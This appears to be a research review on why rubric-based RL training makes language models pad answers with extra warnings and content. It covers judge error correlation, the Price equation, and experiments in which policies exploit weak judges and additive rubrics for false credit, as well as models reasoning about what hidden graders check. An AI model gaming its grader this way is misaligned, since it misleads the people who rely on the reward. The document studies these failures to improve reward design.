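Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this process an exact form. They call any measurable property of an answer a trait. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in one answer, such as the number of warnings, and let $T$ be its average over everything the policy might write. Let $\omega$ be the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. The new average is the mean of $\omega s$, the old average is the mean of $s$, and the mean of $\omega$ is 1. The change in the average is therefore a covariance:

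$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for changes in an individual's trait between generations, which is zero here because a given text has the same number of warnings whichever version of the policy wrote it.

Suppose a policy gives one warning in half of its answers and two in the other half. The judge above passes 80% of the answers with one warning and 96% of those with two, so 88% pass overall. If an update makes every passing answer 1.06 times as likely as before and every failing answer 0.56 times as likely, answers with two warnings grow from 50% to 52% of the total, and the average number of warnings rises from 1.50 to 1.52. The covariance gives the same increase of 0.02. Hundreds of such updates can produce a strong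 habit, and no step in the calculation uses the model's beliefs about the judge.

Selection can work only on variation that already exists. Soubki and colleagues trained a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and sixteen possible answers to each, and gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality but wasn't part of the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, but it could not change if no answer had it. Similarly, training can't push a policy that never writes three warnings towards writing three until some of its answers contain them.

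Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, which was right in 10% to 90% of cases depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The trait was how strongly a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers on 512 test questions. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change in that pull. This match suggests the measurements are sound, but the equation is true by definition and doesn't explain why a trait covaries with the reward.

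That limitation matters for hedging, because a trait can spread without helping. If thorough answers pass more often and also tend to contain more warnings, training will increase the number of warnings even when the extra ones never change a verdict. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. A rise in warnings during training therefore does not by itself show that they worked as insurance. To test that, researchers would have to add or delete warnings in finished answers and have the judge grade the answers again. Biologists ran a similar experiment on male widowbirds, which have very long tails. Males with extra feathers glued to their tails had more success in mating.

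Some models also reason explicitly about the grader. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog quotes several extracts from the reasoning that models write out before answering. In an impossible coding task, the model speculates that hidden tests might check other aspects of its solution. In another task, which forbids using code for intermediate steps, the model reasons that somebody could inspect its tool calls and decides to obey. These extracts show that models can consider what a grader might check, but not that a model adds a fourth disclaimer for that reason.

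The kind of hedging that training produces may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more diverse training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. A habit of writing three warnings helps only on prompts where the grader rewards warnings, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help on any prompt. In the toy model, reasoning that is very rare at the start can still become dominant if the training is diverse enough. The model is too simple to predict whether this would happen in an actual training run.

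Telling a model that an exact program will count the keywords should reduce hedging that comes from reasoning about an unreliable judge, but it may not change hedging that is a habit that training selected. Such comparisons are possible because researchers at OpenAI have already changed models' beliefs about graders by training the models on invented documents.

### When the judge makes the same mistake each time

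The gains of 0.16 and 0.032 from a second and third warning depend on the judge's errors being independent, which they may well not be. A judge that rejects "be careful with ibuprofen" because the sentence doesn't name bleeding will reject the same sentence two paragraphs later.

We can split the errors into two parts. Let $m$ be the probability that the judge can't credit a particular wording at all, and let $s$ be the probability that it notices each copy when it can. Then

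$$P(\text{pass})=(1-m)\left[1-(1-s)^n\right]$$

With $m=0.15$ and $s=0.94$, one copy passes about 80% of the time, as before. But two copies now pass 84.7% of the time and three pass 85.0%, and adding more copies never raises the rate above 85%. If $m=0.2$ and $s=1$, so that the judge's errors are the same for every copy, repetition doesn't raise the pass rate at all.

Paraphrasing a warning improves the chance of passing more than repeating it verbatim. If the judge's errors on one wording are independent of its errors on another, two different warnings pass 96% of the time. In this example, a paraphrase raises the probability of passing by 0.16, and a verbatim copy raises it by only about 0.05. Hedging against a judge should therefore lead to varied restatements. Verbatim repeats should be common only where a program counts them or where they serve another requirement, such as length.

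Studies of panels of judges give some idea of how much of the error is shared. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority as correct. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the number of independent judges that $k$ judges are worth is

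$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

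The exact figure depends on the judges and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges comparing pairs of answers, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two judges in that study differed only in the random seed of their training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. That is higher than the average of 0.24 between different models, but low enough that the two still made many separate mistakes.

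These figures don't transfer directly to repeated sentences. The formula describes votes by separate judges, while a policy that repeats a warning shows the same words to one judge in a single reading. Copies of one sentence have far more in common than two models do, so the correlation is probably higher. At a correlation of 0.9, any number of copies would count as at most about 1.1 independent ones.

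The most relevant evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which took 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, and gave the same cases to three language models. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with 120.7 expected. One interpretation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly favours one verdict, and every judge follows it even where the human label differs. If so, the error lies in how the criterion applies to the text being judged, and another copy of that text won't change it.

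Judges' verdicts are also partly random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often the same judge changes its verdict when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Nearly all the difference came from how many cases had unstable verdicts, not from how unstable the verdicts were in each case. This instability gives the policy a reason to make a borderline warning clearer, but less reason to repeat it, because random variation between runs affects the verdict on the whole answer, not on each sentence separately.

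Developers can reduce the random part of a judge's error by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran judges fifty times per question, found that the benefit levels off after about twenty runs. A majority vote can't remove an error that the judge makes on every run. Training one policy on single verdicts and another on majority verdicts would show whether the random part causes any hedging.

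A judge that hardly ever misses an item that is present is a more serious problem for this version of the explanation. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 apply ten-item checklists to short science answers. It rejected only 0.1% of the items that were present. With $q=0.999$, a second copy raises the chance of a pass by about 0.001. Almost all of the judge's errors were credits for items that were absent. The errors were also clustered, with 5 of 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors.

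Zhu constructed short answers in which each item had its own sentence. A judge probably misses more in a 10,000-character answer, and a weaker judge misses even more. But that would favor stating the warning once and prominently, because padding makes any single sentence harder to find. Hedging against oversights therefore explains a second, differently worded disclaimer much better than it explains many identical ones.

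### Why a modest goal may have no stopping point

Well before anyone trained language models on rubrics, writers on AI risk discussed a similar problem, which was whether a machine with a limited goal would stop after achieving it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it might not. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* gives the case of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even when it appears to have made ten, it can never rule out a miscount or a false memory. Becoming more certain of the count is therefore always worth more to it than doing nothing, so it can always use more resources for checking.

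Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's goal looks limited, since it gets no extra reward for each bucket. But a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has buckets to spare, can still raise that probability by adding water, because the cauldron may leak or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. The broom is therefore uncertain about both the result, as with the varying word count, and the standard, as with a hidden rubric.

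Soares treats the broom's indifference to everything else Mickey cares about as a separate fault in the goal, but the flood requires both that indifference and some remaining doubt about success. Once the broom is 99.9% certain of success, more water can raise that probability by at most 0.001. Under the stopping rule, any penalty above 0.001 per bucket would therefore make the broom stop, and even a much smaller penalty would stop it before long.

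One apparent remedy is an agent that accepts a good-enough result, which economists call a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) imagines one that values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected nine. It stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten, whereas an agent that maximises the expected value of a capped goal would keep counting. But Armstrong argues that the satisficer is not safe either, because it could also meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser by definition achieves at least as much expected value, and becoming one may be the easiest route for a machine that can rewrite itself.

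Commenters objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to become a maximiser. One of them also described a case where it must become one to meet its target. An agent with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and receive ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine, so it could expect exactly nine. Another commenter pointed out that "content with nine" could mean capping either the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Only the first lets the agent accept a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips.

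A pass/fail reward caps the reward for each result, and training raises the average reward, so the policy corresponds to Armstrong's obsessive counter, not to the satisficer. GRPO has no setting at which a 90% pass rate is good enough. Quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good options instead of taking the best, are a later attempt to build in such a limit. The part of the argument about self-rewriting doesn't apply to ordinary training, since the policy doesn't choose its own reward or algorithm.

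These arguments explain why a limited goal contains no instruction to stop, but they don't show that the surplus will be large. Bostrom's agent has unlimited time and can act on a one-in-a-billion doubt. A language model in training writes a single answer, and selection can respond only to failures that occur in the sampled answers. By the earlier calculation, the pressure to add more fades at two or three warnings, or at about fifteen keywords. A policy that reasons explicitly about the grader could go further, because it can guard against a failure it has never experienced.

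### Uncertain legal standards

People subject to vague laws face much the same problem. A company must take "reasonable" care without knowing how much care a court will consider reasonable. Calfee and Craswell analyzed what the company should do and concluded that uncertainty can lead to too much compliance or too little (*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, 1985; published in a journal as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, 1986).

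In one of their examples, $x$ is the risk that a railway's sparks will set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway gains $B(x)$ from running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and the expected damage to others is $L(x)$. The court will set a maximum permitted risk that the railway doesn't know in advance. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the limit turns out to be below $x$, and a railway over the limit pays for all the damage, the railway can expect

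$$P(x)=B(x)-F(x)L(x)$$

Let $x^*$ be the risk that is best for society as a whole. At that point, a small increase in risk changes the railway's expected gain by

$$\frac{dP}{dx}=\left[1-F(x^*)\right]L'(x^*)-F'(x^*)L(x^*)$$

The first term is positive and encourages carelessness, because the railway may not have to pay for the extra damage. The second is negative and encourages caution, because each reduction in risk makes the railway less likely to have to pay anything. If the second term is larger in magnitude, the railway takes more care than it should. This can happen even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and risk aversion makes it more likely.

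The second term exists because the penalty jumps at the limit. A railway just over the limit pays for all the damage, while one just under it pays nothing. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a rule under which the railway pays only for the damage beyond what the limit allowed. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so the second term disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. Pass/fail criteria have the same jump as the first rule, since an answer with four uses of a word gets none of the credit that five would earn. If four uses earned most of the credit, the policy would have less reason to keep a safe distance from the threshold.

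The railway model covers all the kinds of uncertainty in this explanation. A railway that doesn't know the limit corresponds to a language model that can't see the rubric. Calfee and Craswell add that the effect on incentives is the same if the court makes random errors in measuring conduct, or if the legal standard applies to an outcome that the railway only partly controls. The first case corresponds to a judge that sometimes overlooks warnings, and the second to a word count that varies from answer to answer.

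A policy can also comply too little if its reward penalizes length. With a penalty of 0.05 per warning, a policy following the stopping rule gives one warning if the judge notices each with probability 0.99, two if the probability is 0.8, and six if it is 0.3. If the probability is 0.04, the policy gives none, because even the first warning would lose more reward than it would be expected to gain. As the judge gets worse, the best policy therefore hedges more up to a point, then gives up on the criterion. The railway always gives up some profit when it reduces risk, but a policy whose reward ignores length loses nothing by adding a warning, so it has no reason to give up on the criterion.

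Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that exceeding the law's requirements by a wide margin brings no benefit, so an agent already behaving optimally should change its effort only slightly when uncertainty grows. Likewise, if adding text has a realistic downside, hedging should add only a little beyond what the criteria require, such as a second warning or a few spare keywords. If an answer contains several times as much as it needs, then adding text has almost no downside, the grader is very unreliable, or the excess has a cause other than hedging.

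## The explanation from rewards that pay for additions and charge nothing for excess

Hedging leads to a lot of surplus text only if adding text has almost no downside. Many rubrics create that situation because they list dozens of things to include and hardly anything to avoid. On this explanation, surplus text builds up because some additions raise the reward and the others don't lower it.

### How rubrics divide their weight

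Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics that language models wrote. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unsorted. An addition that newly meets 1% of the presence criteria, measured by weight, would therefore raise the reward by 0.9 points out of 100, and it would have to break more than 10% of the absence criteria to cancel that gain. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the split is 76.1% to 22.5%, and breaking 3.4% of the absence criteria would cancel the gain from newly meeting 1% of the presence criteria.

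The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts, warnings and headings that a good answer contains, but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, padded or off-topic.

Economists have studied the same problem in how firms pay people. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, in which people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that can be measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a stronger version for cases where the real value of an outcome depends on several attributes, but the reward depends on only some of them and always rises when one of those rises. If optimising the reward converges on an outcome, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimiser could give up some of that attribute to get more of a rewarded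 one.

For a rubric, the omitted attributes would include brevity and relevance. But a pass/fail reward doesn't always rise when a response adds more of what the rubric rewards. A second warning about bleeding adds no reward once the first has met the criterion, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it unless the first might fail.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

A policy can gain undeserved reward because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the resulting answers but had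 no part in training.

The table compares candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong fails, medicine | Wrong passes, science | Wrong fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
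| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed, and the weaker judges did so by a wide margin. But some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' verdicts with those of human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, and only GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse.

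Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the policy's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, these false passes rose from 39% of new credits to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, they stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

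The share can also rise because genuine improvements run out, even if false passes don't become more numerous, and that seems to have been part of the cause here. In medicine, the panel's score for the weakly judged policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the weakly judged policy also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, and then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450, while the strongly judged policy reached 0.319 and roughly stayed there. *MetaRubric* also reports a training reward that rose while stronger judges found fewer criteria met.

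The 53,447 false passes were of three kinds. In 36.0%, the judge passed an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out a required reason or qualification. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted related content, often anything on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

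Mahmoud and colleagues also showed the policy the rubric. The panel then gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. The weakly judged policies, answering without the rubric, never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The model could therefore already write most of what the rubrics required, but lacked information about which items they would list.

The same comparison can show when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers from the policy when it was given the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers became without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, although nothing in the training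 reward indicated a problem.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A strong judge eliminates most of the false passes, but the rubric is still incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

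The ratings without the rubric used a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Safety barely changed. The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably influenced these ratings. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but judges without this instruction might have objected less to the length.

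The weak judge was also a larger problem than the incomplete rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the better judge removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The rubric can account for at most the remaining loss, since even the strong judge made mistakes.

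The next table shows how often the strongly judged medical policy met each kind of criterion.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
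| Obeys a prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, accounting for about a fifth of the total gain despite carrying only a twelfth of the weight. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suggestion that a policy can easily earn credit by appending stock disclaimers. As before, though, a higher pass rate does not show that the disclaimers were unnecessary.

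Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that heavy formatting may satisfy the style criteria, but the evidence for this is weaker. Scores on the style criteria started high and rose by only 5.7 points, and meeting these criteria correlated with answer length at 0.11, compared with 0.42 for safety disclaimers.

Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, because hard prompts produce both low scores and many errors, which would distort correlations across prompts. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and made more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to meeting presence criteria. Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Meeting absence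 criteria was unrelated to length.

Mahmoud and colleagues warn that these results are correlational and don't establish a mechanism. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. To test the cause, they propose changing the weights and adding criteria against specific faults.

Their results on HealthBench can't replace such a test, because they trained the policy only on RubricHub and used HealthBench only for evaluation, including for the disclaimer criteria discussed earlier. On HealthBench, overall quality fell by just 0.24 points and answers grew by a factor of 1.7. HealthBench's rubrics can't explain why the policy's answers to these prompts were shorter and better, since they played no part in training, although Mahmoud and colleagues call the milder pattern consistent with those rubrics being more balanced.

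### Easy criteria in place of a critical one

A rubric's effect also depends on how the training adds up its verdicts. In the invented ibuprofen rubric, advising the reader to ask a doctor first has a weight of 1.0. Naming bleeding as the danger has a weight of 0.7 and mentioning paracetamol 0.3, for the same total. If neither answer contains misinformation, one that gives only the advice and one that gives only the two facts both score 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, even though the answer without the advice is clearly worse for someone taking a blood thinner.

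*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and considers it the main weakness of a weighted sum. A reminder to drink water and a correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance can earn the same reward. The policy can produce the reminder almost without fail, but it may lack the clinical reasoning that the decision requires. A policy that improves its score by the easiest route will therefore add reminders.

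The experiment behind this argument trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three runs per method. Doubao-mini was the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on HealthBench for coverage and "appropriateness". The coverage score used HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. The appropriateness score used criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Agreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts and physicians' was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 among physicians.

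With the usual weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and saved the model at intervals, most of the fall, from 55.8 to 35.9, came in the first 50 of 300 updates. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

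Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 65.7% of medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

The researchers also tested the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The table shows the results for the weighted sum and for two alternatives: the same criteria in groups where all must be met, and ProRubric, the paper's own method.

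| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes the reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward. An answer therefore gets a higher reward if it drops the advice and adds a name.

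Another edit added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. It raised the reward by 22.7 points, much more than naming did. Since the reward consists entirely of verdicts on criteria, the gain must have come from criteria that the material happened to meet or that the judge mistakenly marked as met.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric changes how the reward combines the criteria. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as recognising an emergency or planning an examination. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

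$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the answer fails any criterion in the group, the product is zero, and so is the group's credit.

Let $W$ be the total weight of all the groups, and suppose the policy meets each criterion $i$ independently with probability $p_i$. Improving at criterion $i$ then raises the expected reward at the following rate, where the product covers the other criteria in the same group:

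$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{W}\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

Suppose the advice to ask a doctor and the warning about bleeding form one group, with a total weight of 1.7 out of 2.9. Under the weighted sum, a policy that goes from never mentioning bleeding to always mentioning it gains 0.24, whatever else it writes. Under grouping, the same change gains 0.53 if the policy advises asking a doctor 90% of the time, 0.18 if it does so 30% of the time, and nothing if it never does. The warning can no longer make up for missing advice, but it can still make up for failures in other groups.

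ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition under which the group gets no credit. For one training prompt, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 separate criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the group on possible causes fails if the answer gives only harmless explanations. The judge returns a single verdict for each paragraph.

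Other methods also limit how much success on some criteria can make up for failure on others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no credit for an answer's content if it fails any essential criterion. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit the answer earned elsewhere. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the criteria as a graph and adjusts each one's credit according to the criteria it depends on.

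*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several rewards for the four-billion-parameter model. Lengths are in characters.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
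| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone doesn't account for the poor advice. A policy can write less and still omit the decision that matters or make it hard to find.

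Changing the weights also made little difference. In that run, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the score, and gave a negative weight to criteria that required needless tests. But the score was still a sum, so the policy could make up for failing one criterion by meeting several others.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model's probabilities. At its strongest setting, the penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed two-thirds of the gain in coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty works only by preventing the model from learning.

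Training a model to imitate good answers from RubricHub, instead of using rubric rewards, raised its appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, so the training data did not cause the problem.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blame criteria missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames adding up the scores for each criterion. The best evidence for the second explanation is that grouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, or about a third. The gain ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points across the three runs.

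The other changes in aggregation are less clean tests because they also, in effect, add criteria. With one overall score, the judge reads the whole checklist and rates the answer from 1 to 10. In the experiment with edited answers, this score fell by 4.5 points when the researchers added a needless test, although no criterion forbade it. The judge must have applied a standard that wasn't on the checklist. ProRubric's failure clauses explicitly add criteria by naming faults that the original checklist left out.

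The researchers also added a criterion to every rubric that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Without any grouping, this raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised the total recovery to 17.1 points. The two remedies seem to address different parts of the problem, and 11 of the 28.1 points remain unexplained.

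The added criterion warrants caution for two reasons. It is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria that measure success, so some improvement is unsurprising. It also seems to work mainly as a rough penalty for length. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the key advice raised it only to 57.1%, about the same rate as for paraphrased answers.

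Ryu and colleagues had less success with similar changes. In one run they added two general criteria to each rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, and in another they increased the weights of absence criteria. On RubricHub's medical test prompts, neither change shortened answers by more than a tenth, and both trained policies won fewer than one in ten comparisons with the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the two general criteria won 18.5% of comparisons. Weight may explain part of the difference from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the added criterion accounted for between a sixth and a third of the rubric.

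Both diagnoses leave most of the problem of surplus text unsolved. Even with the added criterion, ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to the sum across groups, which still rewards additions. Grouping affects the content of the policy's additions more than their amount.

### Writing and science

Rewarding additions does not harm answers in every field. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing and scored each on 200 prompts, using four general criteria for appropriateness. With the weighted sum as the reward, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

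The improvement in writing is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the explanation. Adding unrequested material to a writing answer raised the reward by 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine. The same additions made writing answers fail the criterion against redundancy more often than in any other field. Yet in blind comparisons of 300 pairs, one judge never preferred the untrained model and the other preferred it in only 4.

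The researchers suggest that writing policies may add new material throughout the text instead of at the end. But when they compared both placements at similar lengths, the reward was nearly the same in medicine and science and only slightly different in writing and dialogue. The cause is still unclear. The untrained model's pieces may have had too little in them, so that adding material improved them. Extra material is also more useful in a story than in advice to a parent with a feverish baby.

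In science, the two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 blind comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained policy in 15, with the rest undecided.

They probably weighted completeness differently, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had detected the redundancy. When it checked redundancy separately, the trained policy's answers that it had preferred passed at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's. It apparently gave the added completeness more weight than the extra length. That tradeoff might suit a researcher surveying a field better than a student who wants one result explained.

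Grouping the original criteria also helped less in science, by about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points. Science criteria often require a specific derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by naming a term. Science questions also have about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, compared with 27 to 32 positive criteria in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

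### When excess is free but earns nothing

A reward that doesn't penalize excess allows surplus text but doesn't by itself produce it. GRPO gives two answers that meet the same criteria the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the longer one. Over many updates the amount of extra text might drift up or down by chance, but nothing would push it steadily upwards. A steady increase requires additions that sometimes raise the reward, as in the earlier case of a judge that may overlook a warning, or that tend to occur in answers that pass for other reasons.

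Adding a needless medical test had almost no effect on the reward, changing it by 0.3 points, less than a paraphrase did. If the lack of a penalty were enough to produce surplus, trained policies should recommend many more needless tests than untrained models do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't report how often they do, but researchers could count these recommendations in the answers they already have.

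The two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment provide indirect evidence. The rubrics were the same under both judges, and neither setup penalized length, but medical answers grew by a factor of 4.1 under the weak judge and 2.8 under the strong one. In science, the factors were 2.4 and 1.6. The missing length penalty can't explain this difference, and the obvious candidate is the weak judge's readiness to give credit. Chance may also have contributed, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of field and judge.

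The medical gap might have been larger if the policy had been allowed more than 2,000 tokens. Growth by a factor of 4.1 implies answers of roughly 8,500 characters, which is close to what fits within that limit.

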